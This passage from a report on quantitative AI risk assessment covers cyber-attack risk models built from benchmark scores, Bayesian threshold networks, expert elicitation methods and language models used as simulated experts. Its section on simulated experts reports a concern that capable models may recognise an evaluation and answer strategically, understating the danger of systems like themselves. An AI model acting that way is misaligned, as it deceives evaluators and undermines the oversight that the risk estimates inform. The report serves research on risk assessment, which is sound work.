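In the first row, the analyst multiplies the four probabilities to get the chance of overall success. In the second, an attacker who succeeds at the first step succeeds at all of them, so the chance of overall success equals the chance of succeeding at any one step. An expert asked about each step separately would give the same four numbers in both cases, but the first analyst would report that AI doubles the risk and the second that AI raises it by a fifth. In dollars, however, AI adds more harm in the second case ($20 million) than in the first ($13.4 million).

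Real attacks probably fall somewhere between the two rows. A skilled group is likely to do well at every step, and an AI model that helps with one step probably helps with others. Jackson and colleagues note in their survey of open problems that most current risk models assume independence and that this is rarely justified. Estimating the dependence directly takes a lot of work, since the number of pairs that might be related grows from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten.

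Multiplication still gives the right answer if analysts estimate how likely each step is to succeed once the attacker has completed the earlier ones. In the second row, the first step would then have a probability of 0.5 and the other three a probability of 1, which gives the correct 50%.

### Six steps from a test score to an estimate

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), also at SaferAI, describe how to estimate expected harm from benchmark results. They intend the method to cover the four risks named in the EU code of practice, but have tested it mostly on cyber-attacks. They do not claim that it works for diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption.

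The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues define each one by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Existing classifications of these three give 560 combinations in the cyber domain, which is too many to analyse. The researchers drop implausible combinations, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military sites, and favour those that have been common in the past or where AI seems likely to help.

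They then build a risk model for each scenario. For deliberate attacks, they split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. They divide the attack itself into steps small enough for an expert to reasonably estimate, which also shows where a defence would help most. But a detailed list of steps will omit some routes to success that an expert judging the attack as a whole would allow for.

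The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers have little or no help from AI. The estimates draw on historical rates, case studies and incident reports, and at least one specialist reviews them. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This tested only one reviewer and could not show whether the other nine probabilities were right.

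Next, Murray and colleagues choose indicators, which are measurements of an AI system that bear on some part of the risk model. Red-teaming and controlled studies of how much AI helps people would be more informative, but both are expensive and soon go out of date, so they use benchmarks instead. They look for benchmarks that researchers respect, that contain relevant tasks and that the best AI systems cannot yet complete, and then rank the tasks by difficulty.

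The fifth step connects the test to the risk model. Experts assume that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times in ten. They estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that system would be to complete a particular step of an attack, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. In a hypothetical case, the estimates might rise from 20% at baseline to 25% for an easy task and 45% for the hardest. When a new AI system comes out, an analyst can find its score on this scale and read off the probability without consulting the experts again. The difference from the baseline is the estimated uplift. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier tried this on a smaller scale and concluded that the language models of the time gave attackers a slight uplift.

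The last step combines the estimates. Experts give a range for each factor as well as a best guess, and multiplying only the best guesses would ignore the ranges. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the annual harm and repeats this many times. An analyst can use the resulting distribution to make statements such as "there is a 90% chance that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

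In each round, the computer takes all its values from the same expert, because an expert's estimates tend to be related. Suppose one expert expects 50 attempts a year with a 5% success rate, and another expects 150 attempts with a 15% success rate. They predict 2.5 and 22.5 successful attacks a year, an average of 12.5. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each value, the average would fall to 10, and some rounds would combine one expert's number of attempts with the other's success rate, a pairing neither expert believes.

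The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about average harm, not how much harm varies from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risk where rare disasters account for much of the total, and recommend modelling those disasters separately.

### Nine risk models of cyber-attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include sabotage of infrastructure and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment. The paper measures harm only as economic damage in dollars. This simplifies comparison, but a death after an attack on a hospital would count only through its economic cost.

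They considered more than 20 cyber benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software weaknesses from programmes that pay people to find them. For each scenario, they estimated annual losses at three levels of AI ability: the baseline, the best AI systems as of October 2025 (which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks), and a hypothetical system that could reliably solve every task in both.

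Of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached, nine supplied estimates for one of the nine risk models, ransomware attacks on small businesses. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, a full set would have required 50 estimates from each expert, and the process takes weeks or months. For the other eight risk models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human specialist checked its answers for implausible ones.

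With the AI systems of October 2025, estimated losses rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and they were higher still with the hypothetical system. At the 2025 level, losses from amateurs' fraudulent emails increased the most, because the simulated experts thought AI could already help write personalised messages and gather information about recipients. The researchers found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more.

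The researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference, so the figure of seven out of nine does not mean that AI increases most kinds of cyber risk. Construct validity is also a problem. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the scenario with the largest estimated increase is one for which the test scores are least relevant.

Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large businesses. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found a second cause in the arithmetic. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, and for quantities such as the damage per attack, the method calculates the average from the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value:

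*average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6*

Suppose the best guess for baseline damage is $1 million, with a range from $0.5 million to $12 million, which gives an average of $2.75 million. For damage with AI, an estimator raises the best guess to $1.2 million but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $2 million. The average falls to about $1.27 million, even though the best guess rose. Some of the apparent benefit of AI in these two scenarios may therefore come from overconfident estimates.

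The researchers also calculated how much each of the four factors (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack) contributed to the change in harm. They compared logarithms because the factors multiply. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their success rate, harm would rise eightfold, and the first factor would account for one third of the increase and the second for two thirds. No single factor contributed most in every scenario, and attempts per attacker never contributed most.

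The estimates are very uncertain. Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses. Their probabilities were fairly close, differing by no more than 6% on average, but they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. A few very high values also pulled the average of the human estimates above the middle half of the distribution.

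If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios may be much too low. But nine volunteers are a small group, and nobody has measured the effect that the two groups were estimating. Uncertainty also grew with the assumed AI ability in nearly all the scenarios. All four factors contributed about equally to this uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would still leave the total uncertain.

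Other assumptions raise the estimates. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers get round any safeguards and have full use of the AI system, and they do not model how defenders would respond, for example by using AI themselves. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### A network for judging thresholds

AI companies have published thresholds at which they would treat a model's cyber abilities as dangerous, but many of these are hard to measure. Microsoft, for instance, uses the phrase "meaningful uplift". One of the more precise thresholds, from the AI company Magic, is a tenfold fall in a skilled attacker's costs for certain operations. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using a Bayesian network to calculate how close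 an AI model is to a threshold and to revise the answer as evidence arrives.

Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but mostly to organise a chain of attack steps and multiply the estimates along it. They acknowledge that their cyber networks can't be used to answer every question a full network could, such as how likely one step is to succeed if another does. Jackson and colleagues want to represent more of the surrounding system. Their case study is phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages). A simple phishing network might have arrows running to "employee is deceived" from message quality, email filter strength and amount of staff training. An analyst could then see whether better filters would bring the risk back below the threshold, or whether two safeguards are likely to fail for the same reason.

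The network also gives analysts a consistent way to combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases. Suppose an expert estimates that some kind of fraud succeeds 20% of the time, and the analysts give this estimate the weight of ten cases, two of them successes. They then collect records of 40 real attempts, of which 16 succeeded. The combined estimate is 18 out of 50, or 36%. The expert's estimate matters less as the analysts collect more records.

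Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks suit subjects with little data. They cite studies of ship collisions and of industrial plants, where one small failure can set off others. The industrial example is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk. Jackson and colleagues say Monte Carlo simulation, by contrast, typically needs established historical data, but Murray and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation on a Bayesian network using expert estimates. Both methods can therefore work without much data, and their results then depend heavily on the experts.

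Larger networks are also difficult to fill in. If each variable has two possible states, a variable with three arrows leading to it needs a table with eight rows, and one with ten arrows needs 1,024. The numbers can also be biased. Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports, one of the main sources for a baseline, may exaggerate particular threats to increase demand for security products.

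A standard Bayesian network cannot directly represent feedback, because its arrows cannot form a loop. Successful attacks lead hospitals to improve their defences, which leads attackers to change their methods, which affects how many attacks succeed. If an analyst drew this as a loop, the probability of a successful attack would depend on itself, and the network's rules for calculating probabilities would no longer apply.

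Analysts can partly avoid this problem by giving each variable a separate copy for each period. Attacks in January then affect defences in February, which affect attacks in March, and no arrow goes back in time. But analysts then have to estimate how each month affects the next, and data on such reactions are scarce. They can instead keep a static network and revise it often, or simulate attackers and defenders as individuals who respond to one another. The risk models of Murray and colleagues have the same limitation, since each describes a fixed attack against a fixed defence.

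### What a workshop of 22 experts concluded

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* is a wider comparison that involved the researchers behind both proposals. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance, as well as literature reviews and their own later analysis. They aimed to identify and organise unresolved questions, so the workshop did not test either method on a common case. Because several of the paper's authors had developed one of the two methods, the comparison is well informed but not independent.

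They describe Murray and colleagues' approach as stronger on the details of particular scenarios. It separates the effect of AI from the baseline, expresses harm in dollars and shows which steps hold an attacker back, so it suits a company or government deciding where to spend on defence. The threshold network includes less of that detail so that it can represent the wider system, including defences and the links between variables. It is meant for a regulator who needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold that would trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

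The experts largely agreed that the field will need several risk models, partly because there are different questions to answer. They were less sure how detailed each model should be. Some doubted that the available data justified extra complexity, since a more detailed model needs more numbers and stronger assumptions.

They were also concerned about coverage, because no list of scenarios is exhaustive and the total leaves out harm from anything the analysts did not model. The workshop paper concludes that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed classifications of attacks. Identifying what is missing is harder still for loss of control, which has no past cases to learn from.

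Unanalysed scenarios limit what a regulator can conclude from an estimate of expected harm. Suppose the limit is $5 billion of expected harm a year. If nine scenarios add up to $6 billion, the regulator has evidence that the limit has been passed, and adding more scenarios would only strengthen that evidence. If they add up to $3 billion, the regulator does not know whether the total is below the limit, because the missing scenarios might add another $4 billion. A developer therefore can't show that a model is safe just by adding up the expected harm from the scenarios it analysed.

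A partial total is a lower bound only if the estimate for each scenario is about right. The cyber study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access and defenders do not adapt, which could make its estimates too high, and overlapping scenarios could count the same loss twice. The partial total could then exceed the true one. Before calling a figure a lower bound, an analyst needs to check the direction of these errors as well as the number of missing scenarios.

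### The charge of false precision

Critics object that these calculations make guesses look like measurements. Participants at the workshop similarly warned that finer detail may give a false sense of accuracy when the evidence is sparse. Small errors can also compound. If an analyst multiplies ten factors that are each 20% too high, the result is about six times the true value, yet it may still appear in a report as a precise figure such as "$614 million".

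The modellers reply that a rating such as "moderate" depends on the same guesses, but readers can't see them. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues argue that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. They also point out that the methods now used in nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures show no increase, the model needs correcting, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" could fit almost any result. This advantage is limited in practice because victims often hide attacks and defences change at the same time as AI does, so the yearly figures would probably expose only large errors.

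The reply convincingly defends putting numbers into a risk model, but is less convincing on relying on the final figure. Even a wide range can mislead, because Monte Carlo simulation covers only the uncertainty the analyst puts into it. In the four-step example, an analyst who assumed independence could give each probability a generous range and still overlook the possibility that the steps succeed or fail together. Analysts can guard against this with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and assumptions to see how much the conclusion changes. If dropping the independence assumption would change a decision, the decision-maker needs to know that more than they need a more precise estimate.

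Comparisons of expected harm are often more reliable than totals. Two risk models' estimates of annual damage may differ by a factor of ten even when both predict that one defence would prevent more harm than another. Murray and colleagues recommend using their cyber results for such comparisons, for example to decide which risks to examine first. A pass-or-fail threshold requires a more accurate estimate, because the outcome depends on the absolute number.

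Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in specified conditions however unlikely those conditions are. For example, a regulator might require a reactor to shut down safely after losing any one pump, regardless of how often pumps fail. Developers can seldom offer comparable guarantees for today's AI models, because training produces a model's inner workings without an engineer specifying each part. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, regulators will have to rely more on probabilistic estimates for AI than they do for reactors, with much less data to support those estimates.

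## Obtaining probabilities from experts

Criminals have never used an AI model to shut down a national hospital network, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the probability of such an attack. The lack of past attacks is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the true risk were 26% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of no attack in ten years. Ten years without an attack therefore can't rule out a high risk, and they barely help distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. AI models also improve so quickly that earlier years are a poor guide to the next one.

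Specialists know things that aren't on record, such as how many gangs could run the attack, where similar attacks have failed and how soon hospitals usually notice. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities. Jackson and colleagues think AI risk modellers rely heavily on it partly because existing tests capture so little of a real attack. They also warn that experts struggle to give informed judgements with no data to start from, so elicitation can help modellers get more from limited evidence but can't replace that evidence.

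### Common errors in experts' estimates

Psychologists have found that people misjudge probabilities in fairly predictable ways. They anchor on the first number they see, so an expert who has just read that 25% of attacks succeed may give an estimate close to 25%. They overrate events that come easily to mind, such as an attack in last week's news. They also tend to be overconfident. An expert is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If she gives ranges that she is 90% sure contain the true value, about one in ten should miss it, but most people's ranges miss much more often.

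In a group, a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a famous professor, and members who reach agreement through discussion can feel more certain than their evidence justifies. They may also be answering different questions without realising it. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a risk modeller comments that experts often disagree about what a question means, even when it concerns a very narrow step.

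In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the questions from the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues to language models playing the part of experts. The briefing gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000, so the size of the ransom could mean either $550,000 for each victim who pays or $165,000 averaged over all successful attacks. Most of the simulated experts started from the lower figure, so their estimates were too low. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one of the two language models came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability.

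### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It lets experts consider one another's arguments without the pressure to conform. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The experts revise their answers, and the facilitator repeats the cycle until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds are over. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can change their minds without embarrassment.

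The process is slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study usually takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. The American nuclear regulator drew on several hundred experts over several years for a risk assessment of five nuclear plants, published in 1990.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. For each risk within their expertise, the experts estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm in the five years to September 2030. Assuming companies and governments took no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, it was 21.5%.

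The 95% confidence interval around that average, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but the whole group could still be wrong. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, so two experts could both answer 20% while one imagined a pandemic and the other a market crash. The 24 risks also overlap. For example, a single AI-designed pathogen could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Readers therefore shouldn't combine the figures as if the risks were independent. Under that assumption, 18 risks that each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would give an 85% chance of at least one.

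The IDEA protocol is a modified version of Delphi in which the experts talk to one another and do not have to agree. Its name comes from its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private first estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see the range of estimates and question one another's reasons.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

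For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Considering the limits first makes experts less likely to anchor on a single number. Experts choose their own level of confidence, so analysts often rescale the ranges to make them comparable. Suppose an expert's best guess is that 20% of attacks succeed, with a range of 10% to 30% and 60% confidence. To turn this into a 90% range, an analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, which gives 5% to 35%.

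Murray and colleagues used IDEA in one of the six steps of their method to estimate how much AI would help cyber-attackers. They gave the experts short calibration exercises and had experienced forecasters probe the experts' reasoning during the discussion. To save time, they did not ask how AI would affect attack steps that attackers already complete more than 85% of the time.

Experts can move closer to agreement after a discussion without their answers improving. Lorenz and Fritz found that the human experts in the ransomware study moved towards the panel's average in the second round without giving the average as a reason. Some may have heard a better argument, and others may have wanted to stand out less. Analysts should therefore keep the first-round estimates, which show how much the experts disagreed before they influenced one another.

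### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in a 1991 book, gives more weight to experts who do well on "seed" questions, whose answers the analysts know and the experts do not. Each expert answers perhaps 10 to 20 of these alongside the real questions, all from the same field. For a panel on hospital ransomware, analysts might ask what share of victims in an insurer's unpublished records paid the ransom.

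The expert answers each question with three values. She thinks the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, an even chance of being above or below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest. If she is well calibrated, then of the true answers to 20 questions, about one should fall below her lowest value, nine between her lowest and middle values, nine between her middle and highest values, and one above her highest.

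| | Below lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above highest value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal result | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.00014 |

An expert's calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, get a result at least as far from the ideal. Expert A's ranges missed the true value four times instead of the expected two, which could easily happen by chance. Expert B's ranges missed it ten times, and the probability of a perfectly calibrated expert doing so badly is about one in 7,000.

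An expert could avoid most misses by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated her probability is compared with an even spread over all the plausible answers. An expert who estimates that 25% to 35% of victims pay is more informative than one who estimates 5% to 90%.

The analysts multiply each expert's calibration and information scores to get a weight, and they can set the weight to zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Suppose Expert B's narrow ranges give her an information score of 2, while Expert A scores 1. Her weight is then 0.00028 and his is 0.62, so he has more than 99.9% of the influence even without a cut-off. Cooke chose this weighting so that experts would not gain influence by being precise but wrong.

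Performance weights have an unfair advantage over equal weights if analysts test them on the same seed questions they used to set the weights. A better test sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the combined estimates on the rest. In such tests, performance weights have usually produced more accurate estimates than equal weights, but by a smaller margin, and not in every panel.

Weighting may also make little difference to the central estimate. Lorenz and Fritz re-examined a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the study's performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weight median that Lorenz and Fritz obtained. Nobody can yet tell which method is more accurate, since the sea level in 2050 is still unknown.

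The AI studies have not used performance weights. Saeri and colleagues report panel averages, and Murray and colleagues give each expert an equal chance of selection in their simulation. Good seed questions are hard to write, and answering them would add work for experts who are already hard to recruit. An expert who knows what past ransomware victims paid may also be no better than others at judging what attackers could do with next year's AI models. Still, even a few seed questions would help identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, which affects every later calculation.

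### Combining estimates that disagree

Suppose three experts estimate the yearly probability of a major attack at 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 12% and the median is 5%. A third way to combine the estimates is to take the geometric mean of their odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70. The cube root of their product is about 0.0611, which converts back to a probability of 0.0611 ÷ 1.0611, or about 5.8%.

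The choice of rule for combining experts' estimates matters a lot when the estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, as they often do for rare disasters, and little when the experts roughly agree.

| Three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 5%, 6% | 5% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 1%, 5%, 30% | 12% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 1%, 5%, 60% | 22% | 5% | 8.5% |
| 0.01%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 1.3% |

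High estimates strongly affect the mean, while very low ones barely change it. The mean is suitable for calculating expected harm when one of the experts may be right but nobody knows which. If the attack would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $1.2 billion using the mean but only $500 million using the median. A government that budgeted using the median would not account for the larger expected loss if the expert with the highest estimate were right.

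The median protects the result from one careless or extreme answer, but it does so even when the expert has a good reason for that answer. The geometric mean of odds uses every estimate and treats differences as ratios, so moving from 0.01% to 1% counts as a large change. This makes sense if one expert has strong evidence that the attack is almost impossible, but it is risky if she is merely overconfident, because a single answer of 0% would reduce the combined estimate to zero.

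If a regulator's limit were 10%, the mean of the original three estimates would exceed it, but the results from the other two rules would not. Assessors should therefore choose the rule before they see the answers, and publish the individual estimates so that others can try a different rule. They should also find out why the experts disagree before averaging their estimates. If the third expert knows that most hospitals share a supplier with poor security, the other two may want to change their estimates.

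### Specialists and trained forecasters

Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. They usually know less than specialists about biology or computer security, but they have practice in starting from past frequencies and revising their estimates in small steps. Their record is limited evidence that they would forecast accurately on technical questions or over several decades.

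Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because distinguishing 24 technical risks requires technical knowledge. They accept that this choice may have made the estimates less well calibrated. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of catastrophe, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But the threshold for a catastrophe in one such tournament was 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the Delphi study, so the difference in definition explains part of the gap.

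Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been too low, so a lower estimate is not necessarily a better one. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares predictions for several benchmarks with the results. The median forecast was about right for two benchmarks and fairly close for two more, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Epoch AI suggests this was because some respondents did not extend the existing trend and many overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores on a cybersecurity test. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs studies with specialists and superforecasters, also reported that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

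The Cybench error matters for risk assessment because Murray and colleagues use that benchmark to estimate how much AI helps attackers. A panel could judge the effect of each level of ability perfectly and still underestimate next year's risk if it expected AI systems to reach those levels later than they actually do.

Assessors can separate these two judgements by asking conditional questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3% at baseline and at 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the difference is about 1,200 expected deaths a year.

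Forecasters could then estimate when AI systems will gain those abilities, while specialists estimate what would follow. As a rough illustration, we can treat 0.3% as the risk without the abilities. If forecasters think there is a 20% chance of AI systems having them by a given year, the overall risk for that year is (0.2 × 1.5%) + (0.8 × 0.3%), or 0.54%. If they think the chance is 80%, the overall risk is 1.26%. Underestimating AI progress could therefore more than halve the estimated risk, even if the biologists were right about everything else.

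This division of labour helps less when the two groups disagree about the consequences themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how researchers brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century, and tried to find out why they disagreed. For an assessor, a shared list of the events that would change each side's mind may be more useful than an average of two incompatible views.

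### Surveys of opinion

A survey can also collect experts' views, but the results are not probabilities. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Respondents rated their agreement that each measure would effectively reduce each of four systemic risks, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

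Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Pre-deployment risk assessments (70% to 86%) and independent audits before release (62% to 87%) also had wide support. These percentages are shares of respondents, not estimates of how much risk a measure would remove. Nine out of ten experts could agree that a measure works while each expects it to cut the risk by only 1%.

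Respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This was a reasonable way to compare the measures in principle, but it leaves out many of the ways they could fail. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people they had selected for their expertise, and a quarter replied. People from industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% (about six people) of those who replied. Few respondents would therefore have to carry out the measures themselves, so their near-unanimous view that the measures are technically feasible deserves some caution.

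A structured elicitation would need a question with a measurable answer, such as "By what percentage would successful attacks on hospitals fall within two years if the ten largest AI providers shared their incident reports?" Each expert would give a range, see the others' reasons and answer again. Doing this for 27 measures and four risks would take much longer than a survey, so a survey is a sensible way to shorten the list first. The written reasons from the survey can also go into the briefing for the elicitation.

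Saeri and colleagues' study shows how much the form of a question can affect a ranking. They asked experts to estimate the severity of AI risks and to name their three greatest concerns. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by estimated severity but eighth among the named concerns. This difference may come from who answered as well as from how they understood the question, because everyone could choose from all 24 risks when naming their concerns, but only those with relevant expertise estimated each risk's severity.

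### Language models as simulated experts

Because specialists are scarce, Murray and colleagues use a language model to play them in most of their cyber risk models. The language model must first analyse a benchmark task and work out how an AI system that could solve it would help an attacker. It must then set the lowest and highest plausible values, check its first answer for over- or underconfidence, and compare the estimate with real-world conditions. The researchers repeat this for each expert profile, such as a specialist in staging mock attacks on company networks, and average the answers.

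Murray and colleagues report that Quarks and colleagues, also at SaferAI, tested this approach in four ways in 2025. The simulated experts could tell difficult hacking tasks from easy ones. They gave attackers a higher chance of success when the AI system was more capable, and adjusted their estimates sensibly when attackers or defences became stronger. Their estimates also closely tracked those of one of two human groups. In a separate consistency check, estimates based on two cyber benchmarks differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. An estimator that was always too low could pass most of these tests, so Jackson and colleagues describe the results as coherent and plausible in direction, but not yet shown to be accurate in absolute terms.

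Matching human estimates is a weak test of a language model when the humans disagree with each other. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* reports two human panels' estimates of how likely attackers were to develop working malware with AI help. Lorenz and Fritz found that the two panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.1, one of the language models they tested, differed from the first panel by only 5. Nobody knows which panel was more accurate, so the similarity between GPT-5.1 and the first panel does not show that either was right.

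Lorenz and Fritz looked for firmer evidence by testing simulated experts on a task with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a cyber benchmark and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the other systems' results. The two most advanced models used to simulate experts were wrong by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems would have been wrong by 12 to 20 points. The simulated experts did far worse when the researchers withheld the names of the systems and the benchmark, so they had evidently been using prior knowledge of both.

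However, predicting a test score is easier than predicting what criminals will do. The simulated experts were also overconfident, as their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On questions with less information available, their estimates diverged from those of human experts. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea level in 2050 under strong warming, their medians were about half the human median.

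Simulated experts also vary less than their different profiles suggest. Lorenz and Fritz found that answers from different expert profiles on the same language model differed on average by only 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after a round of feedback. Answers from the same profile on different language models still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Five profiles on one language model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five independent experts. Assessors who use simulated experts should combine language models from several developers and treat the differences between models as a better guide to uncertainty than the differences between profiles.

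Asking AI models to judge the risk from AI models is circular, even when the models come from several developers. If language models misjudge their capabilities in the same way, their estimates will share the error. Jackson and colleagues add that more capable models may recognise that they are taking part in an evaluation, which could bias their answers or even lead them to answer strategically. A model that understated the danger of systems like itself would make its own release look safer. Policymakers may also be reluctant to accept an estimate that no human expert endorses, however well it performs.

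One clear advantage of simulated experts is that repeating an elicitation takes little effort. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 newer observations of the ice sheets, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. A human panel would have needed to reconvene. An assessor could use language models to find which of several hundred estimates vary most, and save the human experts' time for those. The human experts should answer without seeing the simulated estimates, so that they don't anchor on them.

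Both kinds of expert need testing against results neither has seen. Murray and colleagues want to publish their predictions before researchers run experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. If a panel predicts that access to an AI model will raise novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, and the experiment finds a rise to 22%, the analysts have good reason to revise that part of the risk model.

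## Studying what people do with a model

Researchers who want to know how much an AI model helps people usually run an uplift trial. They give two groups the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Testing the model alone can't replace a trial, because people may ask the model the wrong questions, miss its mistakes or lack the manual skill to follow good advice.

"Uplift" has more than one meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND has used it to mean any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while Britain's AI safety institute has used it to mean help that AI might give bad actors in causing real-world harm. A trial with law students and a trial about weapons can both count as uplift studies, so readers need to check what the participants were doing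 before treating a result as evidence about risk.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first decide whose abilities to measure. Real attackers won't volunteer, so students or professionals take their place, usually without an attacker's motives. Participants' skill also affects the result. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% and an expert team's from 40% to 50%. The novice's relative gain is larger, but over a hundred attempts by each group, the model would add an average of one success for novices and ten for expert teams. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the biological risks, therefore recommends reporting uplift separately for each type of user.

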